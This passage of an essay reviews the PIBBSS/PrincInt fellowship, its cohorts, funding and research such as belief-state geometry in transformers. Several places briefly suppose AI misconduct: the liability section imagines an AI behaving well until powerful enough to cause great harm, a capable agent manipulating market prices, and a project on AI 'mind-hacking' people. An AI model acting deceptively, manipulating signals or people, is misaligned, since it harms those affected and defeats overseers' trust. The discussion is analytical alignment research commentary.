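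People also learn many customs by watching others, so the project has much in common with its human model. Its weakness is that it assumes what most others do is worth following. An agent that joined a corrupt office would learn corrupt customs just as easily as good ones, and an agent that has learned a good rule still needs a reason to keep it when nobody is watching.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wrote a policy proposal during the same fellowship. Tort law makes those who harm others pay compensation. Weil would hold AI companies strictly liable, so they would have to pay even if they had not been careless, and would use punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure. Nobody could collect compensation after a sufficiently bad catastrophe, so companies have to pay for that risk earlier, through the extra damages. The proposal applies an existing institution directly and so hardly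 depends on an analogy. However, it relies on smaller accidents happening first, and an AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to do great harm might cause none.

The more recent *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* (2026) tries to cover cells, power grids and markets with one argument. Its title comes from the way power stations coordinate. The frequency of the grid rises when they generate more electricity than people use and falls when they generate too little. Each generator responds to the frequency without knowing the total demand, and together they keep supply and demand in balance. The "virtual governor" is the objective that this arrangement of signals serves, although no generator represents it. Prices play a similar part in markets, as do voltage patterns among the cells of a growing body. Biologists have produced flatworms that regrow two heads by disturbing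 those voltage patterns. This suggests that people can redirect a collective by changing its signals, as governments do with taxes and subsidies.

According to *Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor*, AI agents that join an economy will tend to align with whatever objective its signals serve, which may not be any person's goal. The warning is useful, but "alignment" here means that the parts work together, which they can also do in a system that harms people. The further claim that decentralised systems can be aligned only in this way is close to true by definition, because almost any signal that coordinates the parts would count as belonging to a governor. Economies also differ from power grids in that a generator cannot fake the grid's frequency, while a capable AI agent might find it easier to manipulate a price than to respond to it.

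### Belief states inside neural networks

The direction with the most experimental follow-up comes from the physics of complex systems. Computational mechanics, first developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, describes what an observer must track to predict a process as well as possible. It applies to any ideal predictor, whatever it is made of, so it comes close to meeting Simon's test. For alignment, the question is whether people can look inside a neural network and find out what it represents as true.

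*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen et al., 2024) applied the theory to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The work came out of PIBBSS's affiliate programme, not its summer fellowship. According to an earlier forum post with the same title, it began with funding from a Lightspeed Grant and continued while Adam Shai was a PIBBSS affiliate. Lucas Teixeira, another co-author, also worked at PIBBSS. Shai and Paul Riechers later founded Simplex, a research organisation that has produced much of the follow-up work.

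A belief state is the set of probabilities that an observer assigns to the hidden states of whatever is producing the data. Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B, and the observer starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The machine emits a 1 with probability 0.9 in state A and 0.3 in state B. When the observer sees a 1, the two possibilities have weights of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which add up to 0.6. The new probability of A is therefore

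0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

and the probability of B is 0.25. If the machine stays in the same state and emits another 1, the probability of A rises to 0.9. In the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the hidden state can also change whenever the machine emits a symbol, so the general rule is

new belief = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Here η is the old list of probabilities and x is the observed symbol. T(x) is a table giving the probability of emitting x while moving from each hidden state to each other one.

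With three hidden states, each belief corresponds to a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, the beliefs that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3's next symbol without showing it the hidden states. They then examined its residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. They used linear regression to look for a map from the 64 numbers in the final layer to the ideal observer's beliefs, and found the predicted fractal on a two-dimensional plane.

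A search through 64 dimensions might turn up a pattern by chance, so the experimenters fitted the map to only 20% of the data and checked that it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the fractal collapsed to a point.

Another process emits two random bits followed by a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit but different predictions for later ones. The network represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but much less closely matched distances between next-bit predictions (R² = 0.31). This time the whole pattern appeared only when the experimenters combined all the layers.

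These results show that a network can hold more information about the future than its next prediction contains. However, the processes had only three to five hidden states, and the experiments did not test whether the network used the beliefs it represented. A belief state describes a network's expectations rather than its goals.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later studied how the pattern forms, in *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025). Partway through the network, they found a different fractal. They attributed it to how transformers add up contributions from earlier symbols, giving less weight to distant ones. The final layer still matched the ideal observer's beliefs.

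Size was a more serious problem, because a realistic process could have far more hidden states than a network can track separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of symbols. Tracking every combination of their states would require 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would require 5 × 2 = 10. The trained network used about 10, although the data did not label the separate processes. When the processes were not fully independent, the network still separated them early in training, with some loss of accuracy, and used more dimensions later. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies this approach to interacting agents.

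In September 2026, Balcells, Lee and colleagues extended this research from small networks to full language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six openly available models, not trained for the task, long sequences of letters generated by 40 processes. After thousands of letters, a linear map could recover the ideal observer's beliefs from the models' internal activity, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers changed the part of the activity that carried the belief to represent an unrelated belief, the models' predictions became much worse. Other changes to the same part left the predictions about as good as before. This is evidence that the models use the information, which the 2024 experiments had not tested. The models could already predict the chosen processes well, so the results do not show how common such representations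 are.

Researchers do not know the hidden states behind ordinary text and have no ideal observer to compare the model with. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features arranged in the triangle-like shapes that beliefs should form, and found 13 candidates. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary because features can form such a shape even when their position in it does not help the model predict anything.

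## How the framing guided the PIBBSS fellowship

PIBBSS was recruiting for its first fellowship in January 2022, seven months before Ammann published her post on the space of intelligent behaviour. In the first call for applicants, PIBBSS asked what people could learn from biological and social systems about designing beneficial AI, and invited researchers from fields as far apart as ecology, sociology and statistical mechanics.

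The organisers also argued for learning by analogy before the fellowship began, starting from a book by the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum about what aliens might be like. Kershenbaum argues that evolution constrains what organisms do more than how they look, because function depends less on the details of the environment. People can therefore say more about how aliens would behave than about how they would look. The organisers suggested that alignment researchers could similarly learn about unbuilt AI from well-studied systems.

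The fellowship mostly influenced the post, rather than the reverse. The post appeared on 23 August, when the first fellowship had only a few weeks left, too late to shape the programme's design or the choice of its first fellows. In its review of the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS lists the first posts in Ammann's series among the programme's products and describes their ideas as coming almost directly from the work of running it. Fellows had already discussed strategies for studying alignment, and how to tell a good analogy from a bad one, at a retreat near Oxford at the start of the summer.

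The post may have had more effect on later cohorts. In the 2023 call for applicants, PIBBSS recommended it, and its third section in particular, as a discussion of the "epistemic bet". A year later PIBBSS stated the bet in the call itself. The organisers used the post to explain the fellowship to applicants, but there is less evidence that it changed how they ran the programme, since most of the changes they made after 2022 responded to problems in the first cohort.

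### A translation problem

A finding about brains is useful for alignment only if someone can translate it into a claim about AI. The translator needs to know both subjects in detail, recognise which concepts correspond, and follow the comparison far enough to see where it fails. Alignment researchers were trying to do all of this alone, and they generally lacked the time to learn a second discipline. The organisers named one exception, Steve Byrnes, who had more or less learned neuroscience for this purpose. Experts in other fields rarely knew much about alignment and had no professional reason to learn.

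PIBBSS tried to solve the problem by dividing the knowledge between two people. An alignment researcher proposed a project that drew on another field, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology or economics, and an expert from that field worked on it for 12 weeks with the researcher as mentor.

This arrangement was also the main defence against shallow analogies. A biologist would notice if the mentor had misunderstood evolution, and the mentor would notice similar mistakes about AI. Colleagues in both fields could then criticise the results. To choose between comparisons before anyone had worked on them, the organisers relied on the mentors' enthusiasm. If an alignment researcher was excited enough about a project to supervise it for a summer, they took that as a sign that it was worth trying. They expected many projects to fail and hoped that a few would become research programmes valuable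 enough to make up for the rest.

Enthusiasm is an easy test to apply, but it favours questions that alignment researchers already know to ask. PIBBSS also hoped outsiders would notice problems the field had neglected, and a fellow answering a mentor's question has less opportunity to do that. The test is probably least reliable when a comparison supports the mentor's existing view of AI, because the mentor then has little reason to look for flaws in the comparison.

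### The 2022 cohort

For the first fellowship, 121 people applied. PIBBSS gave about 60 of them a work task, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20, who were joined by 14 mentors. About five of the fellows came from philosophy, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, three from biology and two from economics. Six of the 20 had almost no previous exposure to AI risk, and ten more had heard of it but did not know the technical discussions, so the fellows spent six weeks in a reading group before they started. They received $3,000 a month.

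The organisers judged that 6 to 10 fellows made interesting progress on promising research, and that 11 to 15 gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight considered the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, including six who thought it better.

These figures are encouraging, but they come from the people who ran the programme and were applying for money to run it again. There was no comparison group. PIBBSS might have created one by asking the 20 or so applicants who reached the interview stage but did not become fellows, a year or two later, whether they had moved into alignment anyway. The four mentors who did not answer the survey may also have been less satisfied than the ten who did.

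Outsiders could do little to check the judgements, because few results were public. The review praised three pieces of work, on how brains shape their own rewards, on goal-directed behaviour as a dynamical system, and on how well people could resist corruption or "mind-hacking" by future AI. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why it did not link to any of them. The organisers replied that much of the research was still unpublished. Some teams had submitted papers or wanted to develop their ideas further, some had to consider whether publication could be harmful, and some projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own work. PIBBSS let fellows and mentors decide whether to publish, and offered to discuss a more detailed evaluation with anyone who assessed such projects professionally. When another reader asked about past projects under the 2023 call, PIBBSS said that most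 fellows were still working towards publishable results.

This was a reasonable policy towards the fellows, though it left the strongest claims about the first cohort without public evidence. The organisers considered the shortage of finished work one of the programme's main failures. They partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for papers when a forum post would have exposed the ideas to criticism sooner. A programme that recruits academics for their expertise will have trouble avoiding this delay. For example, a paper by Sandbrink and colleagues on intrinsic motivation, begun in the 2022 fellowship, appeared at the cognitive science conference CogSci in 2024.

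### Why machine learning was the hardest target

The organisers divided the 2022 projects by the part of alignment they were meant to help. Their percentages are approximate.

| Target area | Subject matter | Share of projects | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Concepts of agency, optimisation and cognition | 25–30% | about 5 |
| Alignment of complex systems | Adaptive behaviour in systems of many types and sizes | 20–25% | about 4 |
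| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | How minds work, and the moral status of digital ones | 5–10% | about 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | Ideas about value learning, interpretability, training and deception in machine learning | 25–35% | about 5 |
| Socio-technical ethics of machine learning | Effects of current AI on knowledge and society | 10% | 2 |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | Experiments and engineering with machine-learning systems | 5–10% | 2 |

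Conceptual work on agency, complex systems and digital minds made valuable progress most consistently, though only about half of its nine projects gained momentum. Projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment, which tries to make systems built with current machine-learning methods safe, had more uneven results, and their mentors were noticeably less excited about them afterwards. There were only five of these projects, so one or two unlucky pairings could explain much of the difference.

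The organisers' explanation is that decision theorists and complex-systems researchers already ask questions close to those of agent foundations and use many of the same concepts, so PIBBSS only had to nudge them towards the versions that mattered for alignment. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about deep learning has no such shared language. The biologist has to identify what corresponds to a gene, a mutation or an environment when developers train a network. That requires a much more exact mapping between evolution and training than anyone had worked out, and 12 weeks is a short time to develop one.

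The prosaic projects that did well mostly belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning. The organisers concluded that they had not taught the others enough of it. They planned to add lessons on learning algorithms and interpretability, and to give more weight to previous experience when selecting fellows for such projects. They may be right, but the successful fellows may also have relied on their knowledge of machine learning, with their original discipline contributing little. The 2022 results are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and this matters because the bet depends on the original discipline contributing something.

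Conceptual projects may also have made the most consistent progress because they had an easier standard to meet. A fellow can clarify what "goal" means without showing that any trained network has goals in that sense, but training a network can disprove a claim about how networks learn. The organisers acknowledge that conceptual research mostly affects alignment indirectly, by helping people foresee how AI will behave or by informing later work on interpretability.

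A larger cohort and better teaching seemed unlikely to remove the difficulty completely. In the 2023 exit survey, which Nora and Dusan quote in their retrospective, one fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be useless for interpretability. The fellow still thought a general theory might connect biological and artificial networks, and considered the geometry of neural activity a good candidate for study in both.

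### Changes to the fellowship after 2022

The second fellowship, in 2023, had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. The fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the 2022 cohort, and most had or were finishing doctorates. They spent the second half of the programme together in Prague and presented their work at a public symposium, which attracted about 170 visitors. Fellows now also had to write three reports, at the start, middle and end, on their goals, their progress and how the project might fail. Nora and Dusan were considerably happier with the research than with the first cohort's, and partly credited the reports.

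A handful of fellows worked without a mentor. Nora and Dusan allowed this only when they liked the proposed research and had evidence that the fellow could work alone, and they thought it had gone well. This eased the shortage of mentors but removed part of the original filter, because no alignment researcher checked each week what these outside experts believed about AI.

Social science remained underrepresented in the fellowship. In 2022 PIBBSS attracted many applicants from philosophy, physics and the brain sciences but few from legal and political theory, institutional economics or sociology, which the organisers called a missed opportunity. In 2023 most projects again concerned natural systems. Nora and Dusan still believed there were lessons to learn from social systems, and said the imbalance arose because they had made more progress with people in neuroscience, dynamical systems,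 natural philosophy and evolutionary theory.

The shortage of social-science projects matters because markets and institutions are central to the case for intelligence-in-the-wild. They are among the few existing systems in which many intelligent agents with different aims have to get along, as may also be true of a world full of AI agents. The fellowship has tested its approach far more in biology than in social science. Gabriel Weil's work on liability, one of the fellowship's best-known results, suggests that the shortage was not due to a lack of good questions.

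### From fellowships to longer research

A three-month fellowship gives researchers enough time to explore a comparison, but often not enough to develop it. In autumn 2023 PIBBSS advertised positions for research affiliates, which paid $5,000 a month for an initial six months and could be extended to a year or more. The first affiliates arrived in January 2024. They had to understand AI risk well already and be able to direct their own research, so the new programme was for people who had largely solved the translation problem for themselves.

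It also marked a change in how PIBBSS chose its subjects. The first fellowship had supported whatever its mentors were excited about, across many fields. In late 2023 the organisers began to concentrate on more specific directions they themselves found promising. In a 2024 funding appeal, PIBBSS described its strategy as speeding up a "science of AI". It compared current AI development to early bridge-building, when people worked by trial and error and many bridges collapsed. PIBBSS wanted a reliable theory of AI before anyone built a system that could cause a catastrophe.

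The appeal places PIBBSS between theoretical and machine-learning approaches to alignment. PIBBSS agrees with theorists that safety needs new concepts, but expects experiments on present models to help produce them. It shares machine-learning researchers' belief in the value of experiments, but criticises them for chasing benchmark scores and some interpretability researchers for doing too little to rule out chance patterns. In Ammann's terms, this strategy draws on tinkering and idealisation as much as on the study of natural systems. PIBBSS also began pairing academics from theoretical fields with experienced machine-learning engineers, which addressed the problem of 2022 more directly than extra lessons. The belief-state research that led to Simplex benefited from this kind of help.

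Ryan Kidd of MATS, a larger programme that trains alignment researchers, gave PIBBSS $25,000 but warned in a comment on the appeal that it might be giving up risky, unusual research for mainstream interpretability. The change could bring in more money, since the big funders had moved towards applied work, but Kidd thought it would be a mistake because the field needed a home for "weird ideas". Kidd also admitted to not knowing how to evaluate such ideas, a problem anyone deciding whether to fund PIBBSS would have shared, and preferred to leave the judgement to experts.

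The 2024 fellowship partly supports Kidd's worry. In its retrospective, PIBBSS reports more work on present-day machine learning, more senior fellows and more research ready to publish than the year before. Six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10. But there was still room for unusual projects. One of the 12 fellows listed was looking for ways to test language models for consciousness, and another was analysing the basic concepts of mind and agency. The organisers wanted a better balance of subjects in 2025.

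Several of the 2024 successes involved people changing fields more than ideas moving between them. Matthew Clarke came from biomedical research and studied how features inside language models occur together. Yevgeny Liokumovich, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, contributed to a mathematical theory of learning. Both brought valuable skills to AI safety, but neither project depended on intelligent behaviour in nature sharing principles with AI. These cases are good evidence that PIBBSS can recruit able researchers, but they provide little evidence about whether its original bet is correct.

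PIBBSS widened its calls for applicants accordingly. In 2025 it also invited people who studied mathematics, philosophy or engineering, and it added a track on cooperative AI for up to six fellows who knew about cooperation, collective behaviour or systems of many agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation paid for the track. The foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* gives the example of Aron Vallinder, who studied when stable norms of cooperation develop among language-model agents playing economic games. His topic is close to the social questions that the early cohorts had neglected, although the track selects for a subject rather than for training in social science.

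### Funding, a new name and the programmes of 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the first fellowship. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, later recommended $239,000 for the programme. Money was still tight in 2024, and the organisers had to cancel the closing retreat. They later regretted this because the fellowship lacked a clear ending. Their main request in that year's appeal was $3 million for 18 months.

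PIBBSS later received much more funding. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants totalling $1,686,290, awarded in April 2025 on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Their stated purpose is a summer fellowship in which academics study parallels between intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems. The funder was still describing the programme in terms of the original bet, even as PIBBSS was admitting people from fields that do not study natural systems.

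The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, and keeps the name PIBBSS for the fellowship. According to a copy of its home page saved in February 2026, it aims to build "scientific foundations within AI safety". The page still describes research that draws on parallels between natural and artificial systems, and one of its listed questions is which principles govern intelligence "across different substrates and scales". That question rests on almost the same assumption that Ammann set out to examine in 2022. The organisation still pursues the original idea, but as part of a broader programme that also includes work that doesn't involve natural systems.

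Some of the newer activities are mainly mathematical. Besides the fellowship and the affiliate programme, the home page lists a six-week residency in applied mathematics, run with the research organisation Iliad in London. PrincInt also advertised two-year postdoctoral positions at the Fields Institute in Toronto on the mathematics of interpretability, including methods from physics for describing very large neural networks.

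After a summer fellowship in London, PIBBSS (2026) announced its first winter fellowship, for about 20 researchers in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS already had a connection there as a partner in the cooperative AI fellowship described in *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (Cooperative AI Foundation). The winter call again invites political and economic theorists, ecologists and linguists, as well as mathematicians and engineers. Applicants do not need a project, because they develop one and find a mentor during the interviews. This gives experts from other fields more chance to influence the research question than in 2022, when the mentors proposed the projects.
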